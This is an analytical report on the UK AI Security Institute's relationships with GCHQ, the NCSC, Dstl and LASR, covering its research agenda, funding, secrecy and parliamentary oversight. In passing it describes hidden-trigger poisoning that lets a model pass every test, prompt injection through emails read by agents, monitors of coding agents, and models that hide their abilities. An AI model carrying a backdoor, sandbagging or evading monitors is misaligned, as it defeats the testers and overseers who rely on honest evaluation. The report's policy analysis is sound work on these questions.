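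Poisoning also matters to AISI because a hidden trigger could defeat its tests. A trigger made of eight random lower-case letters has about 209 billion possible combinations, and a tester checking a thousand a second would need more than six years to try them all. A model could therefore pass every test and still be dangerous if used by whoever planted the trigger.

In October 2025, researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce nonsense whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

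An AI agent can misbehave without an attacker, as happened in AISI's own incident in July 2026. Such cases fall outside Plexal's definition of AI security, which requires an adversary, but within AISI's research on how people can keep control of AI systems. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced a joint AISI and NCSC project on such incidents. LASR was not among the bodies behind that publication.

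### What AISI's partnership consists of

Patrick Vallance, then a minister at DSIT, gave the fullest official description of AISI's relationship with LASR in one sentence to the House of Lords in January 2025. He said AISI was working with LASR and the NCSC to understand how cyber security and AI security affect each other, "coordinating where there are shared objectives" (Parallel Parliament, *Laboratory for AI Security Research*, 2025).

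Coordination could mean anything from officials planning a research programme together to meeting twice a year to check that they aren't paying two teams to do the same experiment.

The next month, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote only that AISI "works with" LASR. In the same letter he gave Dstl a specific task, assessing dual-use science, which suggests he had no similar detail to give about LASR. AISI's research agenda names LASR as one of its partnerships within government, alongside the NCSC and Dstl.

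LASR's other partners often omit AISI when they list the laboratory's members. Oxford's list includes GCHQ, the NCSC and DSIT but not AISI. The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* mentions DSIT and unnamed intelligence agencies. AISI was part of DSIT when LASR began, so these lists may have used the department's name to cover the institute. If so, they became out of date when AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. It is unclear who took over DSIT's place in LASR.

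There is no public evidence that AISI funds LASR, receives money from it, sits on a body that governs it or exchanges staff with it. No known paper or grant credits both. The research on poisoned training data comes closest to a shared project, because the Alan Turing Institute, which worked on it, is one of LASR's delivery partners. But the Turing runs many other programmes, and it is not clear that LASR supported the research.

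Secrecy could explain some of this. In December 2024 Stephen Doughty, then a Foreign Office minister, told MPs that most of LASR's work would be classified (Parallel Parliament, *Laboratory for AI Security Research*, 2024). But an agreement to cooperate can be public even if the research is classified. AISI publicises its partnerships, including a research agreement with Google DeepMind that it has featured on its home page, but no comparable agreement with LASR is public.

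Officials and researchers from the two bodies most likely know one another and compare plans, without a joint budget or programme. That would be enough to justify Vallance's sentence, and would still be useful. For example, if LASR's researchers find a new way to trick agents, AISI can try it on an unreleased model that few academics have access to.

### GCHQ and the universities

The Foreign Office leads LASR. Doughty said that departments had designed it together and that it was "governed to inform the strategies and operations of all relevant departments", according to Parallel Parliament. He also promised to define its research priorities with industry and academia. If LASR has a governing body, its membership is not public.

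GCHQ was one of LASR's founding partners and is part of the collaboration with Cisco. GCHQ's director attended a LASR discussion at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event. GCHQ answers to the Foreign Secretary, whose department runs LASR. These ties give GCHQ good opportunities to influence LASR's research, but no public document shows that it chooses the projects.

GCHQ has an interest in the results because it uses AI itself. In a 2026 speech, Anne Keast-Butler said the agency was building frontier AI more deeply into its operations, for example to translate foreign languages and search large amounts of data. It had also drawn up plans for a national cyber defence system in which AI agents would look for threats to services such as telecoms, according to ITPro's *UK wants an AI-powered anti-hacking system*. These agents would have to read material written by attackers, who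 could try to hide instructions in it, as with the office worker's emails. GCHQ would need to solve that problem before it could trust the system to act on its own.

A secret agency has several reasons to take such problems to universities. Many of the people who understand them are academics, and some are foreign nationals who could not easily get the clearance to work at GCHQ. Businesses and hospitals also use AI models, and they can benefit from a defence only if they are allowed to know about it. Doctoral students may later work for GCHQ or for the companies that protect British networks.

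Like AISI's uncleared staff, academics can help without learning any secrets. If GCHQ discovers that a hostile state is tampering with a particular model, it can ask a university for a general way to detect tampering and try the method in-house. However, an attentive rival might infer what GCHQ has found from its sudden interest in one obscure technique.

The agency can reduce that risk by asking about many problems at once, because readers can't tell from a long list which question is urgent. The NCSC publishes a "research problem book" and added a chapter on AI to it in October 2026. Anyone can work on a published problem, including people with no connection to the agency.

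LASR's use of universities is harder to reconcile with Doughty's statement that most of its work would be classified. Doctoral students normally have to publish a thesis, and academics build their careers on published papers. The universities may be doing most of the open research while government scientists do the secret work, but LASR has not explained how it divides the two. If it classified a student's results halfway through a doctorate, the student could lose years of publishable work.

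Civil Service World reported that LASR's launch partners also planned to work with the Five Eyes countries and NATO allies. Open research makes that simpler, because a Canadian or German university can use a published method without an intelligence agreement. But the research will take time, since an Oxford doctorate usually lasts three or four years and even students who began when LASR launched would be unlikely to finish before late 2027.

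## Whether the security partners shaped the research agenda

AISI's partners could have shaped its research in several ways. They could have chosen topics, for example by persuading AISI to study attacks on hospitals before attacks on banks. They could have made it possible to study a topic AISI had already picked, for example by having a Dstl scientist mark a model's answers about a nerve agent. Their needs could also have helped justify work already under way, because ministers find it easier to pay for research that a security agency wants.

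Only choosing topics would move control of the agenda out of AISI's hands. For the partners to have done that, four things must be true:

1. AISI's agenda changed.
2. It moved towards the partners' concerns.
3. The partners caused the move.
4. No other cause explains it as well.

AISI's research agenda has changed, and some of the change suits the security partners. There is much less evidence that the partners caused the change. AI models' growing skill at cyber attacks better explains the largest shift in what AISI publishes.

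### Why Kyle changed the name

Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that the new name better reflected AISI's focus on serious risks and matched what the public expected of such a body, though he offered no evidence about public opinion. He also cited a clear rise, over the previous 18 months, in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. He argued that Britain could not seize the opportunities of AI unless it dealt with the risks. He mentioned Dstl, LASR and the NCSC as bodies that AISI worked with, but did not suggest that any of them had asked for the new name.

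Ministers gave conflicting accounts of how much was changing. In its press release of 14 February 2025, the UK government called the announcement a "reset" and the institute "revitalised", and said national security would "become" a founding principle of Britain's approach to AI from that day. But the same release quoted Kyle as saying that AISI's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said the institute had focused on security "from the start". Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that national security would "continue to be" a driving principle and that the new name reflected priorities AISI's team had always had.

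Critics such as Hersey, who later saw Beaumont's appointment as a move away from safety, can therefore quote the government in their support, as can anyone who thinks little changed. Neither account is reliable without evidence of what AISI went on to do, because a fresh start makes a better announcement and continuity reassures the researchers and companies AISI depends on.

Kyle was wrong about continuity in at least one respect. In its November 2023 paper introducing the institute, the government planned for AISI to examine biased outputs as part of its work on AI's effects on society. In February 2025 the government announced that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle assigned bias to other DSIT programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funded ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems.

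Dropping research on bias narrowed the institute's scope, but it is poor evidence of the security partners' influence. Neither GCHQ nor Dstl had publicly objected to that research or had an obvious reason to. At most, they would gain any staff time freed for subjects they cared about.

### What AISI has studied

The 2023 paper set out four subjects for testing: dual-use capabilities, effects on society, the safety and security of AI systems, and loss of control. By May 2024, AISI had tested leading models for cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities and checked how well their safeguards worked. The subjects closest to the NCSC's and Dstl's work were therefore on the agenda at least nine months before the renaming.

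AISI's May 2025 research agenda covered cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Criminal misuse was the main addition. Societal resilience and human influence continued the earlier work on society without the emphasis on bias.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 is less useful for detecting a change. It drew on two years of evaluations, and for about the first 14 months AISI was still called the AI Safety Institute.

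AISI's blog offers a rough way to measure the change. The institute listed 97 posts there between February 2024 and late October 2026.

| Period | Posts | Mention "cyber" | Concern misbehaving models or ways to control them |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to the renaming | 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Renaming to December 2025 | 31 | 2 | 8 |
| January to October 2026 | 41 | 12 | 10 |

The cyber column counts posts with "cyber" anywhere in the title or one-line summary. Deciding which posts belong in the last column takes more judgement, and a post can appear in both columns.

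Cyber security's share of AISI's blog fell from 8% before the renaming to 6% in the rest of 2025, then jumped to 29% in 2026. If the partnerships announced in February 2025 had redirected AISI, the share should have risen in the months after that announcement.

AISI's research grew in 2025 through work on how people can safely use AI systems that might deceive or sabotage them. AISI published a software library for experiments on this subject, tests of monitors that watch AI coding agents, and a study of ways to detect models that hide their abilities. Ministers had not singled out this subject as a purpose of any of the four partnerships.

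These counts have serious limits. A post about a grant round counts as much as one about a year's research, and a general post on testing a new model may contain cyber results that are missing from its summary. Above all, the blog leaves out secret work. Only two posts are labelled "Chem-Bio", both from 26 October 2026, although AISI has tested chemical and biological capabilities since its first year. If GCHQ or Dstl steered AISI's classified research, that would probably not appear on the blog.

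AISI's own labels can also mislead. The label "Safety Cases", for structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting, last appears on 10 February 2025, four days before the renaming. AISI published another safety case in May under the label "Red Team", so that research had not ended with the renaming.

The NCSC appears twice in the blog's titles and summaries, for the joint pieces on safeguard bypasses and cyber defence. GCHQ, Dstl and LASR never appear. AI companies appear much more often, as the makers of the models AISI tests and sometimes as its research partners. Someone looking only for visible outside influence would have more reason to ask about OpenAI and Anthropic than about the intelligence agencies.

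### The criminal misuse team

The criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, is the clearest addition to AISI's agenda in February 2025. The subjects the UK government gave it included the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Earlier that month, ministers had announced plans to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for producing such images, and the new team was to support that work.

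Three later posts on AISI's blog fit the team's remit. In mid-2025 AISI described how it was tracking criminal uses of AI. That December it set out its approach to AI-generated abuse images. In early 2026 it published a way to measure how much text-based models could help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

The work on abuse images is the best public evidence that a security partner influenced AISI's choice of topic. AISI otherwise concentrates on the most capable models, but an abuser may need only an ordinary image generator with its safeguards removed. The Home Office's responsibility for policing is therefore a likelier reason for choosing this subject than AISI's interest in frontier AI. However, Kyle announced the team, and it isn't public whether he, the Home Office or AISI proposed it.

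The Home Office is not one of the four partners people usually mean when they suspect intelligence or defence agencies of steering AISI. The team's size and budget are not public, so the team could be a large part of the institute or a handful of people.

### The money and its justification

The extra £120 million that ministers promised AISI in October 2026 is large compared with its existing £66 million a year. Ministers did not announce the period the money would cover. Spread over three years, it would raise AISI's annual funding by about 60%. If AISI received it all in one year, that year's budget would nearly triple.

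Ministers justified the money on both security and growth grounds. In a statement quoted by The Straits Times, the government said the economic benefits of AI would come only if infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". Two days before the announcement, organisations around the world had taken websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Officials must have planned the funding before then, but the episode made it easier to defend.

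This is more consistent with security concerns being used to justify AISI's work than with security agencies choosing that work. A minister who wants money from the Treasury can point to attacks on hospitals more easily than to the possibility that a future model will deceive its developers. Once AISI has the money, it can spend some of it on studying deception. There is no public breakdown of AISI's budget by team, so outsiders can't check whether cyber research has gained at the expense of other work.

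The money in a later announcement is even harder to trace to AISI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists £500 million of new money in the October Budget for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. AISI's £120 million is probably part of the £500 million, so adding the two figures would probably count it twice.

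AISI was already well funded by international standards. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. AISI can therefore afford to study subjects that a smaller institute would have to drop, so its partners have less power to crowd out other research.

### Other explanations for the change

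**Growth policy.** Kyle renamed AISI a few weeks after the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan. In its press release on the renaming, the government presented the institute as a way to increase public confidence in AI and so encourage businesses to use it. It also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services.

This explains much of the language of February 2025 and at least one piece of research, a pilot study published in February 2026 on how much AI models raise workers' productivity at common tasks. AISI did the study with the government's Future of Work Unit, and no security agency had an obvious need for it. But growth was already the policy in 2025, so it can't easily explain why cyber research appeared so much more often the following year.

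Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, 25 days before the institute was renamed. At the Paris AI summit in February, his vice-president, JD Vance, criticised what he saw as excessive concern with safety, and the UK and the US both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Kyle announced the institute's new name within days.

The promise not to focus on "freedom of speech" also makes more sense with an American audience in mind. AISI was not known for research on free speech, but American conservatives had accused technology companies of censorship and of building political bias into AI. Kyle may have wanted to reassure the new administration that AISI would stay out of that argument. No public document confirms this, and the timing is only circumstantial evidence for it.

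Washington's influence plausibly explains AISI's name and its treatment of bias, but does not explain the rest of its research well. AISI later published more about loss of control, a subject closely associated with the word "safety". In November 2026 it helped Burnham argue for international rules on AI, although Trump had dismissed the need for them.

**Models' growing cyber ability** is the strongest alternative to the partners' influence as an explanation for AISI's cyber research, because the timing fits. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks had fallen from eight months to less than five by February 2026, and that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. AISI published many more posts on the subject in the same year.

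AISI wrote several of those posts in response to particular models, publishing cyber results for Claude Mythos Preview in April, GPT-5.5 around the start of May and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. AISI exists to test frontier AI, so it would have studied these models' ability to break into networks whether or not GCHQ was interested. It tested Kimi K3 jointly with its American counterpart and worked with a private company, Irregular, on how computing budgets affect cyber results, so the British security services were not the only ones who wanted this research.

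Adam Beaumont's leadership may also explain the growth in cyber research. He came from GCHQ to lead AISI in September 2025, and at least 11 of the 12 blog posts from 2026 that mention "cyber" appeared before August, when news came that he was leaving. Research takes months to publish, so his priorities could well have started to appear on the blog early in 2026.

The two causes can't be separated completely, but the models are the better explanation. When AISI advertised for Beaumont's successor, it gave responsibility for scientific direction to the chief research officer, not the director. AISI also continued its cyber research after he left, and published the Zero Energy results in December under a director with no known intelligence career. If Beaumont had been the main cause, his departure should have made more difference.

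The partners may still have reinforced a research focus that began in response to the models' capabilities. As AI makes attacks easier, the NCSC has more reason to want AISI's findings and to help produce them. *AI cyber threats*, an open letter from ministers to business leaders, warned that models could now do work that had once required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). According to ITPro, organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

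The security partners had their best opportunity to choose AISI's topics in 2023, when the agenda was still new. Three of the seven members announced for the taskforce's advisory board that September came from national security, including GCHQ's director. If the partners helped choose the original topics, their influence would not show up as a change in the agenda in 2025.

But others recommended that course too. The New York Times traces AISI's origins to a 2023 meeting at Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them telling him that AI was advancing fast, with profound implications for government, jobs and national security. He may then have chosen security officials for the board because he already considered AI a security problem. Without the board's minutes, outsiders can't tell how much its members added. Still, the members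 more plausibly influenced the agenda early on than took it over in February 2025.

### Subjects outside the partners' usual work

Since the renaming, AISI has kept studying how AI affects people's opinions and behaviour. It has published a study of how people use chatbots for political information, large-scale experiments on how AI persuades, and a test of whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when asked. The persuasion experiments appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025.

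These counter-examples are weaker than they look, because GCHQ could have good reason to read the persuasion research. A hostile state could use persuasive chatbots to influence an election, and Kyle said in February 2025 that he wanted to protect Britain's democratic values from people who would misuse AI.

A security agency would have had a less obvious reason to ask for AISI's April 2026 paper on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. AISI found that how people phrase their messages affects how sycophantic the model is. This line of work predates the renaming, since AISI had asked in September 2024 whether people want AI to be more human-like.

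Grants offer another test, because AISI chooses which outside research to fund. On 3 April 2025, seven weeks after the renaming, it announced 20 grants for research on making society more resilient to AI. It had offered up to £200,000 per project, so the round cost at most £4 million. AISI had invited applications the previous October, before the renaming, so the awards show that ministers did not cancel the programme but do not show that they would have started it under the new name.

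The Alignment Project is better evidence, because AISI announced the programme's first grants a year after the renaming. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In February 2026 AISI announced funding for 60 projects, and new partners brought the programme's total to £27 million. That total equals about 40% of AISI's annual funding, although outside partners provide some of the money and the grants may run for several years.

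The security partners could still influence particular topics. The NCSC, for example, could have a strong say in AISI's cyber research and none in its alignment grants. But if the partners controlled the whole agenda, AISI would be unlikely to devote so much effort to subjects in which they have shown little public interest.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

The most prominent example of such a subject is in AISI's letter to the prime minister. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote the four-page letter about AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. The next day, Burnham asked them to publish it and quoted it to a committee of MPs. AISI's directors believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but described themselves as "highly uncertain".

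They were particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable successor without human involvement, which then does the same. They wrote that it "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

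Inc. Russia gives the fullest press account of the evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. AI contributed substantially to more than 90% of its research. Anthropic had not yet seen a new model developed entirely without people.

At OpenAI, the average researcher directed AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half of one at the start of the year. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares in the company. This cost comparison measures how heavily OpenAI uses agents, not how valuable their work is.

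Even partial automation could make mistakes harder to catch. Suppose a company's agents write 10,000 lines of code a day and its staff can check only 1,000. The company would have to slow down or let other AI systems check the rest, and any fault those systems missed could affect the next model. Governments might also learn of mistakes late, because companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them.

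De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged that progress could slow. Companies might run short of computing power or new training data, and models still struggle to interpret ambiguous results on their own. Many of the figures also come from the developers' own assessments, which is an important weakness because the companies decide what counts as AI doing "most of the work" and AISI can't easily check.

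According to press accounts, the letter contains AISI's plan to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering how companies monitor advanced models, how open they are about automated research and how they manage the risks. Developers currently set their own limits on acceptable danger, and outsiders often can't verify that they keep to them. None of the accounts mentions a request for more money, legal powers or closer ties with the security agencies.

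Burnham himself asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent testing, according to 10 Downing Street. AISI was also to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Ministers can therefore shape AISI's agenda openly, by giving it a task and a deadline.

The letter does overlap with the partners' concerns. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, warned that automated research could bring forward the capabilities needed for cyber attacks and biological misuse. The NCSC and Dstl would both want to know about that. But AISI was already interested in the subject by 2024, when it paid the research group Epoch AI to explore what AI researchers expected from the automation of their own work. AISI was then still called the AI Safety Institute, and Beaumont was still at GCHQ.

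## Independence, secrecy and where the institute should sit

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, gave the prime minister a blunt warning in their letter of 29 November 2026, but the public could read it only because he asked them to publish it. GOV.UK lists the Prime Minister's Office, not AISI, as the letter's publisher. The directors were free to warn him in private, but it is less clear whether they could have published the same warning against his wishes.

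### Three kinds of independence

*Independence from developers* would let AISI test a model without the company's agreement, and criticise the model without fear of losing access to the next one. *Independence from ministers* would let AISI choose its own research and publish results that embarrassed the government. *Independence from the security agencies* would let AISI do good work without their help and publish findings they would rather keep secret.

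AISI depends on developers for nearly all its early access to models, because it can't compel them to provide it. It can download open-weight models like anyone else, but only once they are public.

AISI depends on ministers for its budget, its place in government and some of its tasks. In August 2025 Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, also became the prime minister's AI adviser. According to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she would split her time between Downing Street and AISI and report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. She could make sure ministers heard AISI's evidence, but her new job also included helping Britain benefit from AI. That could conflict with her work at AISI if its testers found a serious fault in a popular model.

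Working with Dstl can make AISI less reliant on AI companies but also less free to share its evidence. Suppose AISI finds that a new model could help someone make a nerve agent, and the developer replies that the advice would fail in practice. A Dstl scientist could use secret knowledge to settle the argument. AISI would no longer have to take the company's word, but it would need permission before showing anyone the evidence.

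Legal powers have a similar drawback. If Parliament let the government order companies to hand over their models, AISI would rely less on their goodwill. But a minister would probably decide when to issue an order, and might also want the company involved to build a data centre in Britain. Parliament could protect AISI from such pressure by making it a separate body, but ministers might then lobby less hard for it abroad, and the agencies might share less with it.

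### The case for close ties

The argument for keeping AISI close to the security agencies is short:

1. Judging how dangerous a model is takes secret knowledge about attackers and weapons.
2. The agencies share that knowledge only with bodies they trust.
3. A body that judges how dangerous models are must therefore have the agencies' trust.

How much secret knowledge testers need depends on the test. Checking whether a model had solved Zero Energy required no secret intelligence, but finding out which stage of making a biological weapon is hardest probably requires some. The argument is therefore stronger for chemical and biological testing than for much of AISI's cyber research.

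The agencies apply their rules on clearance and need to know to individuals, so a dozen vetted staff at the institute could work with GCHQ and Dstl while their colleagues worked in the open. A body can also have the agencies' trust without sharing their interests. The MPs and peers on Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, for example, read secret material so that they can scrutinise the agencies that produced it. The agencies' secrecy is a reason for clearances and regular contact, but not for shared leaders or joint projects.

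Supporters of closer ties can reply that a tester can't ask for a report she has never heard of. An NCSC analyst may not realise she knows something relevant until she sees AISI's draft test. People who work together for months will find more of these connections than people who meet by appointment. This is a good reason for secondments and joint reviews, but not for giving an agency a say in what AISI publishes.

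### The case for distance

Scientists publish their methods partly so that others can find mistakes. If AISI had classified its technical report on Zero Energy and released only the success rates, readers would not have known about the router error and would probably have concluded that the models could break into the network from outside.

Some tests, such as those on biological weapons, are too dangerous to publish in full. AISI could still describe its general method and let a few vetted academics check the rest. Readers would have to trust those academics, but that is better than trusting AISI alone.

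The public and AI companies also have an interest in checking the results. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the business committee believes that companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits on AI risk, on what evidence, and what right there is to challenge them. A company can't properly challenge a finding if the evidence is secret. Courts and regulators have formal procedures for testing the secret evidence they sometimes rely on, but AISI has not published any such procedures.

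Security agencies also have their own uses for AI and its weaknesses. GCHQ breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting British ones. If AISI found a way around the safeguards of a model that a hostile government used, it would normally tell the developer, but GCHQ might prefer the developer not to know.

GCHQ has faced this conflict for years with ordinary software. It has a published procedure for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it for its own use, and the default is to report it. This is usually sensible because British hospitals and banks often use the same products as Britain's adversaries. It isn't public whether the procedure covers safeguard bypasses that AISI finds, or whether GCHQ has ever asked AISI to keep one quiet.

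### The AI Now Institute's objection

Heidy Khlaaf objected to AISI's tie to Dstl when ministers announced it in February 2025. Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of large AI companies. She saw the tie as a sign that the government was turning its attention to using frontier AI in defence and national security.

She argued that this could make Britain less secure. Frontier models have weaknesses that hackers can exploit, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive information from a model's training data. Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate these risks, but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to approval of such systems before they were ready, and that developers could not easily patch the faults.

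The announcement does not support her reading of the partnership's purpose. The UK government said AISI and Dstl would assess the risks of frontier AI and did not mention approving systems for the armed forces. There is no public evidence that AISI has approved any.

Her concern is still reasonable, because Dstl belongs to a ministry that may want to buy AI systems. An official could cite a good result from AISI to support a purchase, even if AISI had tested for something else. For example, a model that refuses to help a terrorist may still leak military secrets from its training data.

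Khlaaf proposed independent evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships", so she wanted distance from AI companies as well. Ministers announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day as the work with Dstl, and by her standard that agreement is at least as serious a problem. Dstl doesn't sell AI models, and its expertise could make AISI less reliant on the companies that do, but Dstl would be a poor judge of a system that its own ministry wanted to use.

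### Oversight in Parliament

The Intelligence and Security Committee oversees GCHQ, including the NCSC. It has nine members from both Houses of Parliament. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, they can examine GCHQ's spending, administration and policies, and, within limits, its operations. They see secret material and hear most evidence in private. They must leave out of their reports anything that the prime minister, after consulting them, considers harmful to the intelligence agencies' work.

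Commons select committees scrutinise AISI, but they usually question witnesses in public and don't normally see classified material. Since July 2026 it has been harder to tell which committee is responsible for AISI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined AISI's powers in its November report, but its formal remit is the business department. AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, which the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee normally covers. The business committee can reasonably question Narayan because he works for both departments, but the next AI minister might work for only one.

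| Body | Main committee | Does freedom of information law apply? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Commons select committees | Yes, through the Cabinet Office |
| GCHQ and the NCSC | Intelligence and Security Committee | No |
| Dstl | Commons Defence Committee | Yes |
| LASR | Depends on the member | To its universities, but not to GCHQ or private companies |

Neither of these committees would be likely to see the whole of a mistake in joint work. Suppose AISI bases a test on NCSC intelligence and the result turns out to be badly wrong. The Intelligence and Security Committee could examine the intelligence, but AISI is not one of the agencies it was set up to oversee. A select committee could question AISI's directors, but they couldn't discuss the intelligence in public.

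Parliament might not need a new Act to close this gap. The Intelligence and Security Committee already oversees some security work elsewhere in government under a written agreement with the prime minister. The committee and the prime minister could add AISI's classified work to that agreement and leave the institute's other work to the select committees.

### A request for a joint document

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives people a right to ask public authorities for information they hold. The Act does not apply to GCHQ, so neither GCHQ nor the NCSC has to answer requests. Section 23 also exempts information in other bodies' files if it came from GCHQ, directly or indirectly, or relates to GCHQ. This exemption is absolute, so officials do not have to consider whether releasing the information would benefit the public.

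Suppose a journalist wants a copy of the NCSC's review of Zero Energy's design, with AISI's comments in the margins. She can't use the Act to get it from the NCSC, so she asks the Cabinet Office, which normally has 20 working days to reply. The Cabinet Office can refuse because the review came from GCHQ, even if some paragraphs only repeat advice on the NCSC's website.

AISI's comments are a harder case. A comment that discusses an NCSC recommendation probably relates to GCHQ and is exempt too, but one that is only about the price of a server probably isn't. The Act gives a right to information, not to whole documents, so officials should consider releasing the comment about price separately.

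The Cabinet Office might still withhold some of the remaining comments under section 24, which protects national security more generally. It would then have to show that national security required the exemption and weigh the public interest in disclosure. If AISI had written down something a developer told it in confidence, other exemptions could apply.

The journalist could complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal. Either could decide whether the information came from GCHQ or related to it, but if it did, neither could order its release because the public would benefit. A minister could also sign a certificate confirming that section 23 applied, and the journalist would then have to challenge the certificate before the tribunal.

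She would have a better chance if Dstl had done the review. Section 23 does not list Dstl, and the exemptions for defence and national security require officials to weigh the public interest. She might still lose, but the Cabinet Office would have to justify the secrecy. With the NCSC, it would only have to show that the information came from the NCSC or was about it.

Section 23 allows secrecy but does not require it. AISI and the NCSC already publish joint advice, and they could publish a version of the design review if GCHQ agreed. But when AISI brings the NCSC into a project, the public loses much of its legal right to see the project's papers, even if they are harmless.

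### Did the ties secure access to models?

Close ties could also help AISI get access to models. The United States shares intelligence with Britain, so it might be willing to let a British institute test American AI. The dispute over access in September 2026 is the best public test of this idea.

LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported that Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the Commons early that month about a Financial Times story that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham replied in general terms about the risks and benefits of AI. The Indian Express reported on a letter, published that month, in which AISI said that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

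On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico revealed the White House's request to both companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that it came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

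LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* (2026) blamed the request for Anthropic's refusal to share Mythos 5.1. This is uncertain because the refusal became public about two weeks before the request did. Washington may have made the request before Anthropic refused, as the official's remark about a standing policy suggests. If so, Washington must have treated GPT-6 Astra differently or finished its own testing of that model first, because AISI tested it before its release at around the same time.

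Earlier in the year, the United States had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard.

Britain got no better access to Mythos 5.1 than anyone else outside the United States, which suggests that AISI's security ties did not secure access. The White House request came from an office concerned with cyber security, whose officials should have been among the most likely to value GCHQ's help. A GCHQ official had also been AISI's interim director until August.

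The quick reversal is slightly better evidence for the value of the ties. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest models again. GCHQ may have helped privately, but LBC, citing the Telegraph, credited lobbying by Narayan. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* described a softer American attitude to international AI safety. AISI's technical reputation may have helped too.

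The security ties did not protect AISI when the White House objected, but they may do more in normal times. In August, Narayan called Britain's access to frontier models before release "really, really unique" and said only the United States shared it, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. But AISI also had the promises companies made at Bletchley Park, a large budget and a head start on most other institutes, so there is no way to tell how much the security ties added.

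Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access. They suggest that it help British companies become trusted testers of AI systems, work that the US government would find harder to interrupt. The UK government thinks the testing industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, but AISI would have a stake in the industry's success while helping to set its standards.

### Where AISI could sit

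In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop called Burnham's decision to abolish DSIT, AISI's first home, a mistake. She argued that DSIT could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's digital services. Narayan now had responsibilities in two departments, and neither ran those services. Dunlop also warned that a restructuring can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity.

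According to Raconteur, AISI's own chair, Ian Hogarth, also objected, warning that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision "a big mistake". Downing Street replied that integrating DSIT's functions would put technology at the centre of economic growth. That is a better defence of the new business department than of AISI's move, since AISI went to the Cabinet Office.

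Dunlop's criticism is strongest on AI policy as a whole. The split matters less to AISI, which can test a model without running the government's websites. Hogarth's concern about staff is more relevant, because AISI competes with companies that pay more. There are no public figures on whether people left because of the move. Hogarth, as AISI's chair, was also willing to disagree with a new prime minister in public, which is a modest sign of independence from ministers.

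| Home | Main advantage for AISI | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Science ministry | Close to researchers and technology policy | Less influence over the rest of government |
| Cabinet Office | Close to the prime minister and to national security officials | Easier for the prime minister to direct |
| Security agency | Easier access to secret knowledge | Less public scrutiny and fewer foreign recruits |
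| Statutory body | Harder for ministers to abolish or redirect | Slow to set up, and possibly further from the agencies |

The Cabinet Office suits AISI's diplomatic work. A minister who attends cabinet and has the prime minister's support is better placed to argue with the White House than a junior minister at DSIT was. The risk is that AISI becomes part of the prime minister's political programme. Downing Street announced that Burnham would chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and he has made AI safety central to his plans for the G20. AISI may find it awkward to report that his preferred international standards don't work.

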